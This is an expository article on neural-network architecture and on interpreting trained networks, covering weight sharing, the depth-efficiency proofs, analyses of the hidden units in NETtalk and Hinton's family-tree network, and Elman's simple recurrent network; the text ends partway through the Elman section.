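# Connectivity and architecture in neural networks, from connectionist models to deep networks

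## Units, connections and what separates early networks from deep ones

An artificial neural network is a computing system of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. Researchers have built such networks since the 1950s, at first mainly to model perception and memory, and later also for practical work such as recognising images and producing text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* defines connectionism as the movement in cognitive science that hopes to explain intellectual abilities with these networks. The movement flourished in the 1980s, and deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, grew out of it from the mid-2000s onward.

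A network's architecture and weights together determine what it computes. The architecture is the fixed plan of the network's components and of which components may connect to which. The weights are the strengths of those connections. The designer chooses the architecture, but training sets the weights, and a large network has far too many of them to inspect one by one. It therefore matters how much of the computation an investigator can work out from the architecture alone, and how much requires examining the trained network.

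### Units, layers and weights

A unit does one small calculation. It multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, adds up the results, usually adds a constant of its own (the bias), and puts the total through an activation function f. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, unit j has the output

aⱼ = f(wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + wⱼₙxₙ + bⱼ)

Suppose a unit with no bias receives the inputs 1 and 0.5 through weights of 2 and −3. The total is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If the activation function f is a threshold at zero, the unit outputs 1. If f is the rectified linear function, which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves others unchanged, the unit outputs 0.5. A positive weight excites the receiving unit, and a negative weight inhibits it.

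A layer is a group of units that process the outputs of the layer below in parallel. Input units hold the data, output units hold the result, and the units in between are hidden units. The weights between two layers form a matrix W, with a row for each receiving unit and a column for each sending unit. The receiving layer computes f(Wx + b), where x is the vector of outputs from the layer below, b is the vector of biases and f is the activation function. Depth is useful only if f is nonlinear. If f returned its input unchanged, two successive layers without biases would compute W₂(W₁x), which equals (W₂W₁)x, so a single layer with the matrix W₂W₁ could replace them.

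The usual way to set the weights is backpropagation. The weights start at random values, the network processes an example, and a loss function L measures how far the output is from the desired one. The algorithm then works backwards from the output layer, using the chain rule to calculate how much the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. It adjusts each weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step, and repeats the process with the next example. Connectionist models typically went through hundreds of thousands of these rounds. The hidden units' roles result from these adjustments without anyone assigning them, which is why trained networks need interpreting.

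### Three ways to connect two layers

An image of 28 by 28 pixels gives a network 784 inputs. The network might have a hidden layer of 784 units laid out in the same grid, so that each unit sits above one pixel. If the layer is fully connected, every hidden unit receives input from every pixel, and the layer needs 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights. If it is locally connected, each hidden unit receives input only from the 5 by 5 patch of pixels beneath it, and the layer needs 784 × 25 = 19,600 weights, ignoring biases and the borders, where the patch would extend past the edge of the image. If the hidden units also share weights, all 784 use the same 25 weights, each on its own patch, so the whole layer has only 25 weights. Engineers call this shared set a filter, and applying it across the image a convolution.

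Weight sharing keeps all 19,600 connections but leaves only 25 separate weights to learn. In the weight matrix, local connection fixes about 97 per cent of the entries at zero, and sharing makes the remaining entries repeat from row to row. A fully connected layer could in principle learn the same matrix, but the restricted layer has this structure from the start and has far fewer weights to fit to the same data.

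This design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern worth detecting in one corner is worth detecting in the others. These assumptions are reasonable for photographs but unlikely to hold for the columns of a medical record, whose order has no particular meaning. Each filter detects only one kind of pattern, so practical networks use many. Twenty filters of this size would need 500 weights and produce twenty grids of hidden units.

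### Buckner's contrast

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2019), in *Deep Learning*, used differences like these to separate two generations of network. The typical network of 1980 to 1995 was shallow, with perhaps one hidden layer, and fully connected. It was also uniform, with all units doing the same kind of calculation. The deep convolutional network, the type behind the breakthroughs in image recognition, has many layers and is heterogeneous. Some units apply filters, others rectify the result, and pooling units summarise a small neighbourhood, for instance by keeping only its largest value. Its connections are sparse because most are local. Its designers also take explicit measures against overfitting, which means fitting quirks of the training examples that do not hold for new ones. They may penalise large weights or switch off randomly chosen units during training.

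Buckner was arguing against the view that deep networks are "more of the same", the networks of the 1980s with faster machines and more data. That view has some support. In *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, Millière (2024) listed larger datasets, more computing power and better training techniques among the reasons researchers could train large networks effectively at all. But he attributed their superior performance to the features on Buckner's list, above all depth and heterogeneous components that suit a network to a particular kind of data. The credit is hard to apportion because data, computing power and architecture all changed over the same years. Buckner noted that there was no universally accepted explanation of why deep networks work so well.

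### What depth can save

Buckner rejects the description of deep networks as "more of the same". His argument rests on a proof that additional layers can make a network exponentially more efficient. The description would be fair if the gain were only modest.

The proof concerns sum-product networks, which are related to neural networks but whose units each compute either a product or a weighted sum of their inputs. A shallow network of this kind can compute anything a deep one can, because the deep network's formula can always be multiplied out into a sum of products, but the shallow network may need more units. *Shallow vs. Deep Sum-Product Networks* (Delalleau and Bengio, 2011) compares the number of units needed for a family of functions with n inputs, where n is a power of 4. The deep network multiplies its inputs in pairs, adds the results in pairs, multiplies again, and so on until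 a single unit remains. For four inputs, with all weights set to one, it computes x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Each layer has half as many units as the one below, so the network needs n − 1 units.

Multiplying out the formula gives a sum of separate products. An adding layer doubles the number of products, since each unit adds two sums that share no variables. A multiplying layer squares it, since every term on one side is multiplied by every term on the other. For 16 inputs, the counts from the input layer to the output are 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8. For n inputs, the final count is 2^(√n − 1). Delalleau and Bengio then showed that a network with a single hidden layer needs a separate hidden unit for each of these products, because its output unit must be a sum, its hidden units must be products, and the positive weights prevent terms from cancelling.

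| Inputs n | Layers above the input in the deep network | Units in the deep network | Hidden units a shallow network needs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| 64 | 6 | 63 | 128 |
| 256 | 8 | 255 | 32,768 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,023 | about 2.1 billion |

The shallow network is smaller than the deep one at 16 inputs, but too large to be practical at 1,024. Buckner's argument is strong because this difference in degree becomes so large that, in practice, only the deep network can do the job.

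It is less clear how much this implies for real networks. Delalleau and Bengio did not study learning, and they warned that standard training may not find the compact deep solution even where one exists. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (2015) raised two further difficulties. The proof covers only shallow networks that reproduce the function exactly, when a close approximation would usually do. It also leaves open the possibility that nearly all functions of deep networks have efficient shallow versions, with a few pathological exceptions. *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks* (2014) had already partly addressed the first difficulty. It proved, for a restricted class of sum-product networks, that a shallow network cannot even efficiently approximate some functions that a deeper one can compute efficiently. It also proved that every added layer of products brings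 such a gain, whereas the 2011 result only compared one hidden layer with several. None of this establishes that recognising a dog is one of the functions that benefit from depth. That remains a plausible guess, based on the idea that objects consist of parts, which consist of simpler parts.

Of the items on Buckner's list, the proof also supports only depth. The networks in the family above are sparse as well as deep, with two inputs to each unit, but depth can save units without sparse connections too. Delalleau and Bengio obtained a similar result for a second family, in which nearly every unit takes input from all but one of the units in the layer below. The case for sparse connections therefore has to rest on other grounds, such as the smaller number of weights to learn.

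### Early networks that were not fully connected

Some early networks, built before deep learning, were sparsely wired rather than fully connected.

Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described a machine in which sensory points on a "retina" feed a layer of cells called the projection area. Each of these cells takes its input from points clustered around a centre, and the number of points falls off exponentially with distance. The projection area connects at random to an association area, which connects at random to response cells that also send signals back. In the examples Rosenblatt plotted, a cell has about ten incoming connections. For most of his mathematics he omitted the projection area and connected the retina to the association cells at random, but he noted that local clustering would make the cells sensitive to contours and so improve performance. Learning changed only how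 strongly each association cell acted on the responses, leaving the connections from the retina fixed.

*An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1981) presents a model meant to explain why people identify a letter more accurately within a word than on its own. The model has levels for visual features, letters and words, with one node for each word and one for each letter in each of four positions. Connections run in both directions, but only within a level or between adjacent levels. In an example from *Putting Knowledge in Its Place*, the node for an initial T exchanges excitation with the features of a T in that position and with the words that begin with T. Active words therefore strengthen their own letters, which produces the advantage for letters within words. All the word nodes inhibit one another, since only one word can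 occupy a place at a time. In the original model, letter nodes inhibited one another only within a position, according to the University of Queensland's *The IA Model of Letter Perception*.

Whether this counts as an exception to full connection depends on which connections one considers. Those between letters and words are fairly dense, because a letter can excite the words it fits and inhibit those it does not. Unlike in the typical trained network, spelling fixes the sign of each of these connections in advance, and many of the remaining connections stay within a single letter position.

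The clearest exception is the neocognitron (Fukushima, 1980), whose structure is based on the visual system of vertebrates. It alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells. Each S-cell responds to a particular pattern in a small area of the layer below. Each C-cell takes input from a group of S-cells that detect the same pattern at slightly different positions, and responds when any of them does. The network learns without a teacher by strengthening the active connections of the S-cells that respond most strongly in their neighbourhood. Fukushima's 1975 cognitron could also recognise patterns, but its response changed when a pattern moved. The neocognitron's final C-cells respond to their pattern wherever it appears, and tolerate small changes in its shape and size.

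The neocognitron, from the first year of Buckner's period, already had several layers, components of different kinds and local connections. Rosenblatt's machine falls outside the period. Buckner was describing the typical network, so the neocognitron does not refute him, but it does mean we can't infer a network's wiring from its date. The neocognitron was not trained by backpropagation, which Yann LeCun's digit networks combined with local connections and shared weights at the end of the 1980s.

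### What there is to read in a network

Rosenblatt opened his paper by contrasting two theories of memory. According to the first, anyone who understood the brain's code or "wiring diagram" could reconstruct the original sensory patterns from the traces they left, much as one develops a photographic negative. Rosenblatt favored the second, in which experience alters connections so that some responses become more likely, and no simple mapping leads from those connections back to the stimulus. Anyone who tries to interpret a trained network faces the same problem and has to decide which part of the network to examine.

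The smallest part of a network that can be interpreted is a single weight. In the interactive activation model, an excitatory connection between the initial T and the word "the" has an obvious meaning because the modellers named both nodes. In a trained network, a weight of −0.37 between two hidden units means very little until someone has worked out what each unit responds to.

Starting with the units works well when a network uses local representation, with one unit for each item. McClelland and Rumelhart designed their word nodes this way, while Fukushima's final C-cells each learned to respond to only one training pattern. Backpropagation more often produces distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit helps represent many items. In NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, vowels and consonants each had a characteristic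 pattern of activity across all the hidden units, with no single unit dedicated to either. Such codes can be very compact. Rosenblatt pointed out that seven yes-or-no responses are enough to distinguish 100 classes of stimulus (seven binary digits allow 128 combinations), provided that suitable features exist. Any one of those responses would reveal only a single feature of the stimulus, such as whether it was dark or whether it was tall.

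One advantage of reading patterns is that similar items tend to have similar patterns, so the distances between patterns carry information. These similarities may survive a change of architecture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Laakso and Cottrell (2000) found strongly similar patterns in networks of different structure trained on the same task, using a measure the two researchers proposed. If that holds widely, the task shapes what a network represents at least as much as the wiring does.

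A circuit is a set of units or features, together with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. It is the most ambitious thing to interpret in a network. For example, S-cells that detect the same line at neighbouring positions, together with the C-cell that responds to any of them, form a small circuit that detects the line regardless of its exact position. Explaining a circuit means showing how it produces its result, which requires the weights as well as the activity.

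Claims at any of these levels can rest on two kinds of evidence. To gather correlational evidence, a researcher presents many inputs, records the activity inside the network, and looks for a unit or pattern that goes with some property of the input. This establishes that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. For example, a hidden unit could be active for every vowel and silent for every consonant, yet affect nothing because its outgoing weights are all zero. In 1997, the philosopher William Ramsey raised a more general version of this worry, arguing that the representations people attribute to neural networks play no legitimate role in explaining what the networks do.

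Researchers can test whether a network uses a particular feature, at least in part, by changing something inside the network and observing the output. Millière cites studies of language models in which researchers decoded syntactic features from the models' activity and then altered those features, which changed the models' behaviour in predictable ways. The success of such predictions is hard to explain if the features play no part in the computation.

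The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing a component, or fixing its value, to see what the network does without it. Ablating the idle vowel unit would show that it is idle, since nothing would change. But a unit can have a function even if removing it changes nothing. If two units carry the same information and either is sufficient, removing one has no effect, and a researcher who tests units one at a time will wrongly dismiss both. This mistake is especially likely with distributed networks because they degrade gracefully, meaning that losing a few units makes the output only slightly less accurate. Ablation can also make a unit seem more important than it is. If a unit's value is normally never near zero, setting it to zero gives the following layers an input unlike any in training, and the resulting errors may reflect that unfamiliar input more than the unit's ordinary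 role. Many researchers therefore fix a unit at its average value instead.

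## NETtalk and Hinton's family-tree network: reading small networks of the 1980s

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a network that converts written English into speech sounds. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes a smaller network trained to answer questions about who was related to whom in two invented families. Both networks learned by backpropagation, and in both cases the researchers then examined what the hidden units represented. Hinton could identify what several individual units represented, but Sejnowski and Rosenberg mostly could not and had to look at patterns across the whole hidden layer. The networks' different wiring may explain this, but their tasks also differed.

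### NETtalk's layers and accuracy

English pronunciation is hard to predict from spelling with simple rules. The "a" is long in "brave" and "gave" but not in "have". Commercial text-to-speech systems of the time looked up common and irregular words in a table and applied rules to the rest. Sejnowski and Rosenberg instead trained a network, without a table or rules, on words paired with the correct phonemes, the elementary speech sounds of a language.

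Text passes through a window seven letters wide, one letter at a time. At each step the network has to produce the phoneme for the middle letter, using the three letters on either side as context. Each position in the window has its own 29 input units, 26 for the alphabet and 3 for punctuation and word boundaries, and only one of them is active at a time. The 7 × 29 = 203 input units feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units, 21 for features of articulation and 5 for stress and syllable boundaries. The sound /b/, for instance, combines the features "voiced", "labial" (using the lips) and "stop". Since the output rarely matches any phoneme's code exactly, the program chooses the phoneme whose code makes the smallest angle with it.

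Successive layers are fully connected, which gives this number of adjustable parameters:

203 × 80 + 80 × 26 + (203 + 80 + 26) = 16,240 + 2,080 + 309 = 18,629

The 309 are thresholds, one per unit, which serve the same function as biases. The sum matches the published total only if the input units also have thresholds, but these could not have had any effect because the text alone sets the input units' values.

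Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained this network on the 1,000 most common words in a pocket dictionary until it chose the correct phoneme 95 per cent of the time. A version with 120 hidden units reached 98 per cent. A version with no hidden units, in which the inputs connect straight to the outputs, levelled off at 82 per cent.

Much of English pronunciation therefore needs no hidden layer. Without one, each letter in the window adds a fixed amount to each output unit's total, whatever the other letters are. This works poorly for a letter like "c", which sounds like "s" before an "e" or an "i". An "e" should change the sound of a "c" before it but not the sound of a "d", and a hidden unit can respond to the combination of "c" and "e".

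These percentages count phonemes, and the figures for whole words are much lower. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, gave both for another version of the network, which got 92 per cent of the phonemes but only 56 per cent of the words right on its training vocabulary. This is about what random errors would produce in words of seven letters, since 0.92⁷ ≈ 0.56. Still, the network generalized beyond its training words. After training on the 1,000 common words, the version with 120 hidden units chose 77 per cent of the phonemes correctly across the full dictionary of 20,012 words.

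### Clustering the hidden activity

For any given input, about 20 per cent of NETtalk's hidden units (16 of the 80) were highly active, and most of the others were nearly inactive. The code was therefore somewhere between a local one and one spread over the entire layer. Many units responded most strongly to certain letters or sounds, and one responded only to vowels. But most of them contributed to more than one regularity, so few could have been labelled unambiguously.

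Sejnowski and Rosenberg instead compared the activity of the whole hidden layer for different letter-to-sound correspondences. A correspondence is a letter paired with the phoneme it stands for, so "c" as /k/ and "c" as /s/ count as two. For each of the 79 correspondences in the training words, they took every occurrence and averaged the activity of each hidden unit, which produced 79 vectors of 80 numbers each.

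They then grouped the vectors by hierarchical clustering. Each vector starts as its own cluster, and the procedure repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left, which takes 78 mergers. The distance between two vectors u and v is √Σ(uᵢ − vᵢ)², and the distance between two clusters is the distance between their farthest members. Suppose the layer had only two hidden units, with average activities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.3) for two vowels, (0.1, 0.8) for a "p" and (0.2, 0.9) for a "b". The procedure would first join the consonants, which are 0.14 apart, then the vowels, which are 0.22 apart, and finally the two pairs, whose farthest members are 1.06 apart. The order of the mergers forms a tree whose highest fork marks the largest division in the data.

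In NETtalk's cluster tree, the top fork separated all the vowels from all the consonants. Below it, the vowels grouped mainly by letter and the consonants more by similarity of sound.

The averages show that a "c" came out as /s/, but not which neighbouring letters made the difference. They are also correlational, since nobody altered the patterns to see whether the pronunciation would change. The network's errors do suggest that the distinction between vowels and consonants mattered. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained a network on the transcribed speech of a first-grade child, it began by producing the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling. Well-trained networks rarely confused the two classes, and they mostly confused similar sounds, such as the "th" of "thesis" and the "th" of "these".

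### Different weights, similar clusters

Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The clusters were the same except in some details, even though the trained weights were completely different.

Part of the explanation is that the order of the hidden units is arbitrary. If two of them exchange all their incoming weights, thresholds and outgoing weights, the network still computes exactly the same function. This is called permutation symmetry. Write the network as

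y = f(W₂ f(W₁x + b₁) + b₂)

and let P be a matrix that reorders the hidden units. Replace W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁, and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. Because f acts on each unit separately, reordering its inputs only reorders its outputs, and Pᵀ then puts them back in their original order. The output y does not change. Eighty hidden units can stand in 80! different orders, about 7 × 10¹¹⁸, and every one of them gives a different set of weights for the same function. The random starting weights decide which unit takes on which role, so there is no reason for the fifth hidden unit of one network to resemble the fifth of another.

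Clustering does not have this problem because it uses only the distances between vectors, and reordering the entries of every vector in the same way does not change these distances: ‖Pu − Pv‖ = ‖u − v‖.

Reordering can't be the whole explanation, though. If the three networks had differed only in the order of their units, an investigator could have matched the units one by one. Sejnowski and Rosenberg tried to identify units with the same function in different networks and failed, so the networks must have divided the task among their units differently. The distances between sounds can stay the same even then. Each sound can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, with the activity of one hidden unit measured along each edge. Rotating the points by 45 degrees about the centre changes their coordinates but not the distances between them, and neither unit in the new arrangement matches a unit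 in the old one. The rotated code is not exactly equivalent for the network, because the activation function is applied to each unit separately. But training requires only a good result, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that many different sets of weights gave about equally good performance.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that the detailed connectivity between neurons in the cerebral cortex may not help to reveal what a network does, and that neuroscientists should look for constant properties in groups of cells instead. This fits their evidence as a claim about what different networks have in common. But the weights of any one network determine everything it computes, and anyone who wants to know how NETtalk arrives at the soft "c" in "icy" has to use them. The clusters show which sounds have similar representations in the hidden layer, but not how the network produces those representations.

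### The source of the vowel–consonant split

Verschure (1992), in *Taking Connectionism Seriously*, objected that NETtalk's designers had built its main result into the output codes. He counted how often each articulatory feature occurs in those codes. "Tensed" appears in the codes of nine vowels and no consonants, and "voiced" in those of 21 consonants and one vowel. Only 8 of the 24 features he listed occur in both classes. The target outputs therefore already fell into two groups, and a hidden layer that has to produce them could be expected to show the same grouping.

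In an experiment published five years earlier, Rosenberg retrained the network with a separate output unit for each phoneme, so that no two phonemes shared a feature in the target code. Vowels and consonants still formed the two main clusters, with only two exceptions, so the articulatory code cannot have been necessary for the split.

More surprisingly, the vowels now divided into those produced at the front of the mouth and those produced at the back, and then by the height of the tongue, although nothing in the output code described the mouth. When the network made errors, it tended to substitute vowels that were close in these respects. Rosenberg then found much of this structure in simple statistics of which letters stand for which vowel sounds. These statistics reflect the place of articulation and, to some extent, the height.

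Verschure was therefore wrong about the output features, at least as a full explanation, but he was right in a broader sense, because the network extracted an organisation already present in its training data. Knowing English spelling would have been a better guide to that organisation than knowing the network's wiring.

The smaller clusters are less reliable than the top split of the tree, the only one that appeared in both versions. In Rosenberg's version, the vowels grouped by sound and the consonants by letter, nearly the reverse of the original result. The new output code may explain the difference, but he also trained on far more words, averaged over phonemes instead of letter-to-sound correspondences, and measured similarity by correlation.

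### The family-tree network

Hinton's network learned from two family trees of identical shape, one with 12 English people and one with 12 Italians. Each fact is a triple of a person, a relationship and a second person. The network receives the first two and has to activate the third. Given "Colin" and "has-aunt", it should activate the output units for both of his aunts, Margaret and Jennifer.

| Layer | Units | Input comes from |
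|---|---|---|
| Input | 24 for people, 12 for relationships | one active unit in each group |
| Second | 6 for the person, 6 for the relationship | each group's own input units only |
| Central | 12 | all 12 units of the second layer |
| Fourth | 6 | the central layer |
| Output | 24, one for each person | the fourth layer |

The network departs from full connection mainly in its second layer, where each group of six units receives connections only from its own set of input units. This leaves 24 × 6 + 12 × 6 = 216 connections between the first two layers, where full connection would need 36 × 12 = 432.

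The trees contain 104 triples. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them, in 1,500 sweeps through the set, and kept four for testing. He did this twice from different random weights, and one network got all four test cases right while the other got three. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) presented the same network in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* and mentioned only that it generalised correctly to the four. Eight answers are very few to judge by, but the questions were hard in that the first person in a test triple had never occurred together with the correct answer during training. A method that relied on direct correlations between input people and output people would therefore have favoured other answers.

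The weights into the second layer are easy to interpret, because only one person is active at a time. When the person is Colin, unit j of the person group has the output

aⱼ = f(wⱼ,Colin + bⱼ)

The 24 weights into a unit, together with its bias, therefore determine how it responds to each of the 24 people. Hinton plotted these weights. Unit 1 mainly distinguished English from Italian people, unit 2 encoded the generation, with intermediate activity for the middle one, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position produced very similar patterns of activity. The test results are consistent with this reading, because in every test case the network also slightly activated the corresponding person in the other tree.

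An objection like Verschure's is weaker against Hinton's family-tree network. Each person has a separate unit in both the input and the output, so all pairs of people are equally similar. Hinton chose this coding to remove any cue to the right features. A person's generation and branch of the family are present only in the pattern of the facts. However, Hinton also chose the facts, including two family trees that matched perfectly.

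### How much the wiring explains

Some of this readability clearly came from the wiring. If the relationship inputs had also fed the person units, the output of unit j for Colin's aunts would have been f(wⱼ,Colin + wⱼ,aunt + bⱼ). Its response to Colin would then have varied with the relationship being asked about, and an investigator would have had to consider 24 × 12 = 288 combinations of person and relationship. A hidden unit in NETtalk adds up the weights of seven letters at once, so a list of its weights is a much poorer guide to when it will be active. There are 29⁷, or about 17 billion, possible windows, although English uses only a tiny fraction of them.

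Because of the separation, Hinton also knew where to look for information about the first person. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart recommended such modules for a different reason. A network that represents both chimpanzees and onions as patterns over the same units can't easily represent the two at once. To represent that chimpanzees like onions, it needs one group of units for the animal and another for what it likes. Within each group the representation is still distributed.

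The effect of the groups' narrowness is harder to assess. With 24 units for the person, each person could have had a separate unit, but six units have to be shared. Kruschke (1989), in *Distributed bottlenecks for improved generalization in back-propagation networks*, noted that such narrow layers can sometimes help a network deal with new inputs. But six units that are either on or off can form 64 patterns, enough to give each of the 24 people an arbitrary code, so the bottleneck doesn't determine that people share units by generation.

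That choice came from the task, as a missing feature shows. None of the six person units encoded whether the first person was male or female. Hinton argued that all 12 relationships, such as "aunt" and "nephew", already fix the sex of the answer, so the sex of the first person adds nothing. One of the six relationship units encoded only the sex of the answer. He expected that adding a relationship like "spouse" would have led the network to encode the first person's sex as well. If he was right, the same wiring would have produced different features for a slightly different set of questions.

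Hinton also used weight decay to make the weights easier to interpret. He reduced every weight by 0.2 per cent after each update, so a weight stayed large only if it continued to reduce the error. The network could reach negligible error in 573 sweeps without decay, but he ran 1,500 sweeps with it. However, decay sometimes spread one role over two units with similar weights, each half as large as a single unit would need, because (½w)² + (½w)² is less than w².

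A fully connected network can still be readable. Rumelhart and colleagues also trained a fully connected network with six inputs, two hidden units and one output to detect whether a row of ones and zeros is symmetrical about its middle. The weights into one hidden unit were roughly in the proportions 4, −1, 2, −2, 1, −4, and the other hidden unit had the same weights with opposite signs. For a symmetrical row, the contributions from the two halves cancel, negative biases keep both hidden units off, and the output unit's positive bias turns it on. Because every combination of 1, 2 and 4 has a different sum, the contributions cannot cancel for any other row, so one hidden unit comes on and suppresses the output. The weights and biases explain the entire computation, even though the network has no separate groups of units.

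The wiring of the family-tree network made its units easy to examine, and the task largely determined what there was to find in them. It is impossible to say exactly how much each mattered, because Hinton did not compare his network with a fully connected one trained on the same triples. He called the choice of design somewhat arbitrary. Even in this small, orderly domain, he left units 3, 4 and 5 of the person group unlabeled. English spelling is far less orderly, so NETtalk might not have developed one unit per rule even with different wiring.

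### Damage to the weights

Sejnowski and Rosenberg also damaged a highly trained NETtalk network by adding a different random number to every weight. Numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 had little effect, even though the average size of the weights was only 0.8. Larger numbers made performance gradually worse. When they retrained the network after adding numbers between −1.2 and 1.2, it recovered much faster than it had originally learned from the same level of accuracy.

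They used the result to estimate how much information the network holds. Random changes of up to 0.5 alter a weight by 0.25 on average. If the network tolerates errors of that size, each weight needs only 16 possible values between −2 and 2, which take 4 bits. All the weights together then need about 80,000 bits. The dictionary takes nearly 2,000,000, so the network is too small to have stored it word by word.

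Distributed codes can tolerate such damage because independent errors from many units partly cancel, which could not happen in a code that relied on one active unit. With 16 active hidden units, random changes of up to 0.5 in the weights shift an output unit's total input by about 0.29 × √16 ≈ 1.2. If 16 weights of average size all had the same sign, they would contribute 16 × 0.8 = 12.8. Weights rarely all have the same sign, so the real margin is smaller, but it grows as more of them do.

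The abstract of the NETtalk paper makes the stronger claim that no single link or processing unit is essential. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it changed all the weights slightly instead of removing units. Some of the tolerance may come from the final step, which picks the nearest phoneme and so corrects small output errors regardless of the hidden code.

In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky removed units from several much smaller networks. Performance often stayed acceptable without retraining, which they took as a sign that the networks were not distributing the solution across all their hidden units. A network can therefore be robust to damage either because many units share the computation or because some units contribute little to it.

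### Scoring a unit by its effect

Mozer and Smolensky wrote that anyone who opens up a network sees only "a big pile of goo". They knew of the clustering of NETtalk but wanted to know what individual units were for. Their measure, relevance, turns ablation into a score:

ρᵢ = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i)

Here E is the network's error on the training set. Computing this exactly means running the whole training set again for every unit. To avoid that, they multiplied each unit's output by a coefficient αᵢ, which is 1 for a normal unit and 0 for a removed one, and estimated the effect of removal from the slope of the error at αᵢ = 1:

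ρᵢ ≈ −∂E/∂αᵢ

Backpropagation can calculate these slopes for all units at once. In one test, Mozer and Smolensky gave a network four inputs correlated to different degrees with the correct output. Input A always agreed with the correct output, so the network needed no other input. The figures for weights and relevance are averages over 100 runs.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the correct output | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
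| Weight to the hidden unit | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Estimated relevance | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The weights follow the correlations and would lead an investigator to think that B plays a substantial part. The relevance scores correctly single out A, but they are crude estimates. Removing A raised the error by 5.36, more than ten times the estimated 0.46, because the slope measures the effect of weakening the unit slightly, not removing it completely.

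The score also depends on the error measure. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network with two hidden units on a rule with an exception. The output had to come on when inputs A and B were both on, and also when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit handled the rule and the other the exception. Using the absolute difference from the target, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. Squared error, which training normally uses, reversed the order, with 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit. The network learned the exception last, so most of the remaining error came from that one case, and squaring exaggerated its share.

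Removing units with low relevance scores can simplify a network until a short rule describes its behaviour. Mozer and Smolensky repeatedly removed the least relevant unit, retrained the network and recalculated the scores. On a task with seven input features, of which only two were needed, this procedure kept a sufficient pair in all 100 runs, while random removal would have succeeded in 9.5 per cent. Recalculating also helps with duplicated units, because removing one raises the other's score. However, the resulting rule describes the trimmed and retrained network, and the original may have used more of its inputs.

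A relevance score measures the size of a unit's effect but doesn't show which outputs the unit affects. Sanger's contribution analysis (1989) measured the effect on each output separately. Shultz and Elman (1994), in *Analyzing cross connected networks*, defined a contribution as the sending unit's activation multiplied by its weight to an output unit, and extended the method to networks in which some connections bypass the hidden layers. In these networks the inputs also contribute directly to the outputs, which an analysis of hidden activity would miss. Multiplying by the weight also addresses a weakness in the clustering of NETtalk, which compared only activations and so counted a unit whether or not it affected the pronunciation.

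## Elman's network and the LSTM: connections that carry the past forward

NETtalk cannot use letters outside its seven-letter window, and because each position has its own weights, what it learns about a "c" in one position does not carry over to the next. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) argued that such windows represent time poorly because they put a rigid limit on the length of a pattern, and a pattern that arrives one step later becomes a quite different input vector. He instead fed a network's previous activity back into it. Networks with such loops are called recurrent.

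### The simple recurrent network

Elman's simple recurrent network has the usual input, hidden and output layers, plus one context unit for each hidden unit. After every step, fixed connections with a weight of 1 copy each hidden unit's activity into its context unit. At the next step, the context units feed into all the hidden units through trainable weights, together with the new input:

hₜ = f(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

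yₜ = f(Vhₜ + d)

Here xₜ is the current input, hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden activity held in the context units, yₜ is the output, and b and d are biases. The network shares the weights W, U and V across all time steps.

Suppose a network with a single hidden unit takes "boy chases boy" as input. The unit has no bias and uses the logistic activation function, f(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The weight from "boy" is −1, the weight from "chases" is −4, and the weight from the context unit is 4. The context unit starts at 0.5, as it did in Elman's networks.

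| Word | Input from the word | Input from the context unit | Total | New hidden activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | −1 | 4 × 0.500 = 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.731 |
| chases | −4 | 4 × 0.731 = 2.92 | −1.08 | 0.254 |
| boy | −1 | 4 × 0.254 = 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.504 |

The word "boy" produces an activity of 0.731 when it is the subject and 0.504 when it is the object. An output unit could use this difference to predict a verb after the subject and the end of the sentence after the object.

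The loop can also change which solution a network learns. Elman trained a network with two hidden units on a stream of bits in which every third bit was the exclusive-or of the two before it (1 if they differed, 0 if they matched). One hidden unit became active when the recent bits were the same, and the other when they alternated. Networks that receive both bits at once solve the problem differently.

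### Word classes from word order

For his best-known experiment, Elman generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words and 15 templates. He joined them into one stream of about 27,500 words without marking where sentences ended. The network had to predict the next word at each step. It had 31 input units and 31 output units, with two of each held in reserve, plus 150 hidden units and 150 context units. Connections from the context units to the hidden units made up 22,500 (150 × 150) of its 31,800 trainable connections.

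Elman trained the network on six passes through the stream. Since many words can follow "woman", the best prediction is a set of probabilities. Elman therefore compared the network's outputs with how often each word followed the same beginning of a sentence. The cosine of the angle between the vector of outputs and the vector of these frequencies averaged 0.916, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction.

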